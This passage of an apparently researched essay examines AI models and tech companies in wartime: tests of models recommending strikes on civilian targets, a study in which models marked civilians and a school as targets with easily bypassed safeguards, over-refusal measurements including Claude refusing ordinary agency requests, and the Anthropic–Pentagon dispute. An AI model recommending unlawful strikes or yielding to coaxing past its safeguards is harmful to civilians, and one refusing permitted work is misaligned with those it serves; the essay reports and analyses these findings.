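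The margin of error depends mainly on the 18 split pairs. The usual formula for paired data gives 1.96 × √(18 − 12²/100) ÷ 100, or about 8 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The true gap is therefore probably between 4 and 20 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the observed gap. If the 18 pairs had split 10 to 8, the gap would have been 2 points, well within the margin. Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If each side had sent 100 different requests, the same refusal counts would have given a margin of nearly 12 points, which the 12-point gap would barely have exceeded.

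The margin covers only chance. If the tester chose requests that no real headquarters would send, the result could be precise and still irrelevant.

### Advice on what to attack

Refusal counts don't measure the quality of the advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined this in 90 simulated air wars. In each, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Three models each played the same scenario ten times in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The countries had no real names, so that any difference would come from the region.

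Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o 1.50 and Google's Gemini 2.5 0.90. Llama chose at least one such strike in two-thirds of its simulations, and Gemini did so in one-sixth. To measure moral harm, Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in each strike on a civilian target or on infrastructure that civilians and armies share. Expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

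Region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect strikes on shared infrastructure, such as ports and power plants. Gemini hit these 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Ten runs per region are too few to detect a small bias. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and Drinkall had no human officers to compare them with. Developers have since replaced all three models, so how they ranked matters less than the finding that choice of model had a larger effect than region.

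The same kind of difference appears between large and small models. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, some involving human shields or protected cultural sites. Where the law constrained a decision, the best closed models generally recommended a lawful course, but small models meant for devices in the field recommended an unlawful one in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Compressing a model to fit cheaper hardware made its decisions much worse, while making it reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

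Li and colleagues removed country names from their scenarios, so their results cannot reveal a national bias. The results do suggest that armies without access to the best hosted models would get worse legal advice, which would most endanger the other side's civilians.

### Whether current models refuse at all

In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whether models would mark targets in drone and satellite images. It used 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half marked targets as soon as the testers asked, and that the safeguards of the others proved weak. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that no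 provider's filter blocked any of the testers' requests. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

One test used satellite images of Minab taken before the strike on the school. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it in the plain version of the test, but did so in 28 to 41 per cent of trials in another version. This seems to weaken Albergotti's argument that AI would probably not have made the mistake in Minab, at least for a model working only from satellite images.

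Vals AI did not ask the models to decide on strikes. It also did not measure how accurate they would be in a real weapon or whether their answers complied with the law of armed conflict. Anthropic replied that the examples violated its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models that would cover drones.

A model that marks targets for anyone who asks is impartial in one sense, but its provider would struggle to pass the test of abstention.

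Other researchers have recorded far more refusals because they asked different questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that American veterans had written and a cautious model might decline. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, 1.5 per cent. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and wants them to refuse nothing. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, though the few refusals were concentrated in serious matters such as the treatment of detainees. A provider that publishes a refusal rate ought, therefore, to publish its questions too.

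### Public and government versions

Even a perfect score by the public model would not show that both sides get the same answers, because an army may have a different version. Developers can greatly change how often a model refuses. EdgeRunner's military model answered 3.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, and a version the company had altered to refuse less answered 69.5 per cent. Anthropic told the court that the government's version of Claude also refuses less than the public one.

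Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to behave does not cover every Claude model. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it is for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models "don't fully fit this constitution", but they do not name them there.

In the Iran war, an American officer had the government's version of Claude while an Iran-linked user had the public one, so a paired test of the public version alone would not have reflected the real situation. A useful test would send the American request to the government version and the Iranian request to the public version, but outsiders cannot reach the classified network. Anthropic or an evaluator with a security clearance could run the test and publish only the difference between the answers.

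### Writing the law of war into the model

Models would be safer for civilians on both sides if they followed international humanitarian law (IHL) whoever was using them. *In Claude We Trust?*, by Yuval Shany, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, proposes that Claude's constitution require any use of Claude in armed conflict to comply with the basic principles of IHL. Claude would also flag precautions, such as verifying a target in real time, before anyone recommended an attack. Shany thinks such a rule would protect people better than a contract between a company and a government, because outsiders can hardly monitor what a state does in the name of national security.

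The proposal fits the reasoning behind the constitution. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that clear rules make sense when mistakes have severe consequences, as they do when civilians may die. The Pentagon, which wants "any lawful use", would have little reason to object to a rule that only repeats the law, though it would probably object to a model deciding what the law requires.

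The main difficulty is that the law depends on facts that a model cannot check. Whether a building is a military objective depends on what is happening inside it that day, and a model has only the information in its data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that language models produce their outputs by statistical inference, without verifying them, and can present false information with confidence. An officer who reads that a strike is lawful may stop checking, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that if states accept such outputs in place of a legal assessment, the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall.

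That is a strong argument against letting a model certify strikes, but Shany mainly asks for warnings, which require much less knowledge. A model can detect, without seeing a compound, that its file has no recent image or no record of who uses the building now. In Minab, such a warning would have identified the right problem.

A warning might not have stopped the strike, because commanders there reportedly ignored such alerts. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey (2026) argue that testers should examine the whole system, including the data, the officers, the chain of command and the pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza, too little time to act on even an excellent warning. They add that AI companies leave international law out of the tests they use to decide whether a model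 is safe enough to sell.

A rule that held every army to IHL would make a model impartial in Pictet's sense if the model applied it consistently. But the models tested in *Poli-Bias* applied the same law to the same facts differently when the countries changed. Before relying on such a rule, a provider would need to test it on paired prompts that differ only in the countries named, using the model versions the armies use.

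## When a provider's own government demands more

Anthropic let the American military use Claude in targeting work, then refused some of what the Pentagon wanted. The resulting dispute is the best evidence so far on the test of independence. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from U.S. District Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed.

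### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The company gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

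Anthropic's concern about autonomous warfare was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see what the military asked Claude. The government's version of Claude included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The two sides were therefore arguing about what the Pentagon would promise.

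### The threats, the ban and the label

On 24 February 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

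Amodei refused on 26 February, saying in a public statement that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain label. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and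 baseless'* (2026).

The United States began bombing Iran the following morning, while Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Amodei had already offered to do so, to avoid disrupting military operations, and had said the models would stay available "for as long as required". The events therefore do not show whether Anthropic could have withdrawn Claude from the campaign against the government's wishes.

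Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. Michael had written the four-page memorandum that justified it, in which he called Anthropic "hostile" and the risk "unacceptable". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The label worried customers far from the military. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company or the consequences of dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose at least half its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

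### What Anthropic was defending

Anthropic's refusal did not come from a wish to stay out of America's wars. Amodei opened his statement by saying he believed in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their "autocratic adversaries". He said Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. He added that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had lobbied for export controls on chips. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary too.

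A company can take a side in a war and still be independent of the government on that side. Anthropic shared the Pentagon's aims but disagreed about two uses of its product. Its refusal is therefore evidence only about its independence, and it still failed to abstain.

### Whether an army can depend on a supplier with limits

The government's argument was about reliability. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also said that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving military decisions, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports link that episode to the January raid in Venezuela.

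A commander who has built a planning system around one model has good reason to worry about whether it will work when needed. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

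Anthropic replied that it had no veto and had never objected to a particular operation. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. Each new version replaces the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it first. The "approval role" turned out to be an offer Anthropic had made to Michael in December, under which the Pentagon could call for an exception to one of the two limits.

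By the summer the government no longer relied on the risk of a sudden shutdown and instead warned that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. At a hearing in July its lawyers said AI models were so "enormous and opaque" that the department could not inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

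The comparison with OpenAI also weakens the argument about interrupted operations. OpenAI says it controls the filters around its models, which would give it more technical power to block a request than Anthropic had. OpenAI accepted the clause on lawful use and Anthropic did not, so the Pentagon seems to have cared about whether the supplier agreed to the clause, not whether it could block requests.

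The government's best example of a limit obstructing its work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, exclusive power to review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the law reserved for its review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained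 risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". The D.C. Circuit upheld that label on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
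| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function, with or without bad motives |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Label, government-wide ban and business boycott all unlawful | Label stands |

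Lin found that the measures violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government acted to make "a public example" of a critic. She relied heavily on the government's own statements. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

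Lin held that Congress aimed the 2010 law at covert attacks on military systems, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Lin also found that Hegseth had failed to consider milder measures, as the law requires. His lawyers conceded that he had no authority to order the business boycott.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

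Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog account of the appeal, quotes the majority's view that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". They also cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026), and called the prospect of models shutting down during important operations "deeply sobering" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

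The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, because the 2018 law makes an exception to its notice requirement for urgent national security needs and the judges thought Anthropic had received a fair hearing afterwards.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read the word as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

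The rulings are compatible as interpretations of two differently worded laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two courts' accounts of the motive are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth applied both labels on the same day after the same dispute.

Each court has some evidence for its account. The timing supports the D.C. Circuit, because Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract clause two days before Amodei's public statement. The scope of the orders supports Lin, because a disagreement over military contract terms does not explain why the Treasury and the State Department had to stop using Claude. The Pentagon may have wanted the clause while the president and Hegseth also wanted to punish the company for arguing in public. That would explain the breadth of the February orders, which Lin reviewed and the D.C. Circuit did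 not.

For now, other federal agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The 2018 label still bars it from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

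By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The tools a government has

A government can influence a provider financially by refusing to buy from it, which is the kind of interference Pictet warned about. This pressure works best on companies that want military business. A provider that never sold to an army would lose little directly, though contractors might have to remove its model from their military work.

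The Defense Production Act could apply even to a company that wants no military business, because it allows the president to require firms to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so no court has decided whether it could force a provider to drop a usage limit. In Anthropic's case, the government might not have needed a new model, because the two limits were contract terms. If a provider had trained its model to refuse certain tasks, the government would have to compel engineers to retrain it, which would be much harder to defend in court.

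Export control gives the government power over a provider's other customers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a June order, which came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials that users might get around the models' safeguards. The government did not need a contract with Anthropic to issue the order.

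Since the dispute, the administration has also tried to remove suppliers' power to interfere. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The memorandum directs the security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. A provider that signs such a contract could still object to a use but could not act on the objection while the contract lasted.

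### China and France

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, but a Chinese company would have little prospect of enforcing that in court against the security services. It also could not safely publish the kind of statement Amodei made. Foreign users of DeepSeek or Kimi therefore have to assume that the Chinese state can obtain whatever data the company holds, even if the state has never asked for it.

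American providers also pass information to their government, as Anthropic does with its threat reports. But Anthropic made that commitment voluntarily, and it could fight the Pentagon in open court for months and win part of the case. American providers are much more independent of their government than Chinese ones, although both may end up helping their own side.

France has avoided this kind of public quarrel by working closely with a domestic supplier, Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several related public bodies access to the Paris company's models on infrastructure under French control. Running the models itself protects the ministry from the sudden cut-off that Michael originally feared. It also leaves Mistral with little practical power to stop a use it objects to. French law allows the government to requisition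 goods and services from companies when the nation faces a serious threat, so Mistral's independence in a French war would depend largely on the government choosing not to use that power.

### How much room a provider has

Anthropic partly passes the test of independence. It refused a direct demand from a government close to war, kept its two limits and stayed in business. But it could afford to lose the contracts because it had a large commercial income. A start-up that depended on defence work might have signed within the three days Hegseth allowed, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the next supplier more reason to sign.

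A provider's independence is weakest once its model is inside a military system. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off the Claude that American officers were using against Iran, so its dispute with the Pentagon made no visible difference to the bombing. It could only influence what it would sell next. Whether an American company could refuse all sales to the military during a war remains untested, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling and the government never used the law that might have compelled it to.

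## Cutting off a country or an army

Anthropic lost a military customer that it wanted to keep. Other technology companies have chosen to cut off customers during a war, although their industry had promised to protect everyone equally.

### The promise of a "Digital Switzerland"

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a security conference in San Francisco that the technology industry should operate as "a neutral Digital Switzerland". Governments were hacking companies and civilians in peacetime, and Smith wanted a new treaty, a Digital Geneva Convention, to forbid it. In *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), he compared the industry's role to that of the Red Cross and proposed that companies "assist and protect customers everywhere" and "not aid in attacking customers anywhere".

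That November he extended the pledge beyond customers. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017), he wanted companies to promise not to "help any government attack anyone anywhere" and to "assist anyone who is injured anywhere", as medics do.

Taken literally, these promises would meet the tests of abstention, equal terms and service by need. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, also saw a claim to independence in them. In *Searching for that neutral digital Switzerland* (2017), it took Smith to mean that companies should look after their customers whatever governments demanded.

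In April 2018, 34 companies signed a narrower text, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, with four commitments. The signatories will strive to protect all their users and customers, wherever they are, from cyberattacks, whatever the attacker's motives. They "will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises". They will give users and developers information and tools to defend themselves, and will work with one another, for example by sharing information about threats.

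The signatories' launch release, *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection*, sums up their second commitment as "No offense". But the commitment covers only attacks on the "innocent", so a company may still help one government hack another's army. The Accord also applies only to cyberattacks, so a signatory may store an army's intelligence or help it rank targets. The text does not mention neutrality or set any penalty for a breach.

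### What companies did after Russia invaded Ukraine

Many Western technology companies helped Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Schroeder (2025) used interviews and workshops with executives and officials to find out why in *Building the digital front line*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Ukrainian law barred the government from using cloud services until parliament lifted the ban days before the invasion. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare then helped the government and operators of essential services move their critical data to the companies' servers. The move came just in time, because Russia attacked data centres in the first weeks of the war.

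Companies also defended Ukrainian networks. By May 2022 Microsoft had detected more than 237 cyber operations against Ukraine by at least six Russia-aligned groups, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022). Cloudflare protected the government and telephone companies for free.

SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine less than twelve hours after Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's digital minister, asked Elon Musk for it in a public post. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it, and SpaceX later restricted its use near the front. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant it for "offensive purposes".

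Much of this fits Smith's formula of all defence and no offence, but defence in a war is not neutral. An air-defence crew only defends, yet it takes part in the fighting. Protecting a Ukrainian hospital's computers is compatible with neutrality if the company would do the same for a Russian one. Keeping a warring government's systems running is harder to reconcile with abstention, because the government uses them to run the war as well as the schools.

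Schroeder found that executives most often cited the moral clarity of the war as their reason for helping Ukraine, and one called it the easiest case he could imagine. Neutrality was not among the reasons found. Business interests also favoured helping. Many companies already had staff and customers in Ukraine, and a Georgetown University study found that none of the 18 American companies that gave the most direct help had significant financial ties to Russia. A cybersecurity executive described the access to Russian hacking methods as "a gold mine". Fedorov added public pressure, sending more than 4,000 requests in the first month and thanking or criticising companies by name.

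Fear of Russian retaliation held companies back, as did poor coordination, which led some to build things that Ukraine did not need. Schroeder concludes that companies started helping out of moral conviction but continued because of business interests. Executives had reason to overstate the moral motive, so business interests probably mattered at least as much as the interviews suggest.

### Who left Russia and who stayed

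Ukraine urged companies to cut Russia off from the internet, and many refused. But Cogent and Lumen, which carry traffic between national networks, stopped serving Russia. The resulting congestion slowed connections in Tajikistan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had no part in the war.

Microsoft treated sanctioned customers differently from its other customers in Russia. It kept serving those who weren't sanctioned, such as schools and hospitals, because cutting them off could endanger "innocent civilians including children and the elderly". Google kept YouTube available to Russian users, without advertising, so that they would have another source of news. Its Russian subsidiary went bankrupt after the authorities seized its bank accounts, and only Google's free services continued.

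Cloudflare suspended its paid services in Russia but kept its free ones. Together with its work in Ukraine, this is one of the closest examples of a Digital Switzerland, although its motives were not neutral: it wanted to help Russians get around censorship and argued that the Russian government would celebrate its departure. Windscribe, a Canadian company whose service hides users' browsing from their governments, offered people on both sides an extra 30 gigabytes of free data.

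The Tony Blair Institute welcomed most of these interventions but criticised how companies decided on them. Decisions were ad hoc and sometimes depended on one person, and companies had little ability to foresee side effects. Customers could not have predicted from any published rule which services would continue.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry software, engineering help, cloud services and AI services such as translation. In the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, it also gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. AP noted in *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) that news organisations began to report in 2025 how the ministry was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in the war in Gaza.

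In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that a first review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry did in government clouds run by other providers.

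On 6 August The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them veterans of the unit, had reportedly helped to build a separate, secured area of the cloud for it. Three sources from the unit said that it had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the think tank the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), recounts the investigation.

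Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second inquiry. On 25 September 2025 Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry. Press reports identified the unit as Unit 8200. The inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft has not named those AI services, so it is unclear whether they included the OpenAI models that Azure hosts.

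Microsoft does not read customers' content in such inquiries, so the investigators never opened the ministry's files and relied on the company's own accounts, emails and other business records. Microsoft has therefore not confirmed what the recordings contained or whether anyone used them to choose targets, and the claim about airstrikes still rests on the three sources. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself.

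By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. It appears to have done so within days of the August report, according to the Guardian account in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The cut-off ended Microsoft's contribution to the surveillance, but it probably did little to help the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

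Most of the relationship continued. The ministry still buys Microsoft's software, cloud services and translation, and Microsoft still helps defend Israel against cyberattacks. Smith said the decision did not affect this work.

In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft reportedly fired the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich. IHRB says that other senior staff also left and that Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French branch. IHRB thinks the first review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least".

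Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies, periodic reviews of how its rules apply as circumstances change, and a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It will also reexamine how it manages security clearances in some foreign markets, since clearances can keep employees from reporting what they see. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that the final report omits the departures in Israel.

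### Withdrawing because of a side or because of conduct

A company that stops serving Russia altogether cuts off a dentist in Novosibirsk along with the military's general staff, and nothing the dentist does can restore the service. Microsoft, by contrast, cut off services to one unit in Israel's defense ministry because of how the unit appeared to be using them. It left the rest of the ministry connected and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with Microsoft's terms.

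Invading a country is also conduct, but judging it means judging who is right to fight, and the Red Cross principle of neutrality rules out taking part in that controversy. International humanitarian law binds both sides in the same way, whoever started the war. A company can therefore hold both armies to one rule about how they treat civilians, whereas a rule against serving the aggressor can exclude only one of them. Qualified neutrality might allow a state to favour the victim, but a company that did so would not be neutral in the Red Cross sense.

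A company can cut off a customer for its conduct and still offer equal terms if it would do the same to the other side. This also fits Pictet's idea of impartiality if the rule was in place beforehand. It is less clearly neutral, because the company is publicly finding fault with one belligerent, which the ICRC generally avoids. But the hospital that refused to have an observation post on its roof would have taken sides only if it had agreed. Microsoft's decision resembles that refusal, although Microsoft had already been supplying the army for years.

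It is hard to check whether Microsoft would treat both sides alike. Smith wrote that the company had applied its ban on mass surveillance of civilians "in every country around the world" for more than two decades, but he gave no other example of a customer it had cut off. The ban covers more people than the American AI companies' red lines, which mostly protect Americans. It protected Palestinians, who were neither Microsoft's customers nor citizens of the customer's state.

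Continuing to serve people can be neutral when the service is civilian and both populations get it, but not when it means supplying only one of the armies. Microsoft describes its dealings with the Israeli ministry as "a standard commercial relationship". That may well be accurate, but Hamas had no such relationship with Microsoft. Ordinary trade with one side helps that side, even if the seller has no opinion about the war.

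### What the UN Guiding Principles ask

By 2025 Smith had dropped the Swiss comparison, at least in his message to employees, where he wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country". The company now justifies its decisions mainly by citing privacy and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not legally binding, but they are the most widely accepted account of companies' responsibilities to the people they affect.

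Under the Principles, what a company should do depends on how close it is to the harm. If it causes or contributes to an abuse, it should stop. If it is only linked to the abuse through a customer, it should use whatever leverage it has to get the customer to stop. If it lacks the leverage to prevent the harm, it should consider ending the relationship, and the graver the harm, the faster it should act. A provider whose engineers build a system for a military unit to store intercepted calls probably contributes to the surveillance. If the unit only writes its reports in the provider's word processor, the provider is at most linked to the surveillance.

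War makes the assessment harder, and human rights law was not designed for it. John Ruggie, who oversaw the drafting of the Principles, said that companies in armed conflicts "ought to be looking to international humanitarian law" to avoid contributing to violations. Carrillo (2022), a law professor at George Washington University, quotes him in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place?* and argues that technology companies did not have to choose a side in Ukraine. In his view, a company should first ask what international law requires of the government making a demand.

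Ukraine lawfully suspended some of its human rights obligations because of the invasion, so it may restrict speech in ways that would be unlawful in peacetime. On this reasoning, a company could accept a Ukrainian request to restrict speech and refuse a similar one from a government that had not suspended those obligations, while holding both to the same law.

Companies are supposed to take extra care in war zones, which is called heightened due diligence. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and rights groups, describes the process in *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026). A company decides in advance what events will trigger a closer look, studies the conflict, assesses how its products might affect people there, acts on what it finds, and reports on it. It consults outsiders throughout, including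 the people at risk. When it cannot see how a government will use a service, it should examine that government's human rights record before signing. Rights experts also want contracts to let a company leave if the government breaks the terms or international law.

Suppose a provider has rented cloud storage to a country's interior ministry for years when a civil war breaks out. The contract is the same, but soldiers could now use a database of addresses to find members of one ethnic group. Under heightened due diligence, the provider would review the contract when the war starts, without waiting for press reports of a massacre. Microsoft's first review followed months of press coverage and protests, and its second began nine days after The Guardian's report.

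The Principles do not require neutrality. A company could sell cloud services only to Ukraine, check carefully for abuses and satisfy them in full. If a company sold both armies the same system for tracking civilians at the same price, both sales could violate the Principles. The Principles protect people who might suffer from a customer's conduct, so they are closer to humanity and impartiality than to neutrality.

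### The demand to stop supplying targeting systems

Some campaigners think that due diligence is not enough. More than 200 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and dozens of Google employees, signed the digital rights group Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. They argue that AI lets armies strike so fast that human approval becomes a formality, and that no technical safeguard can currently fix this. In *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Marwa Fatafta of Access Now calls tech companies "the new arms dealers".

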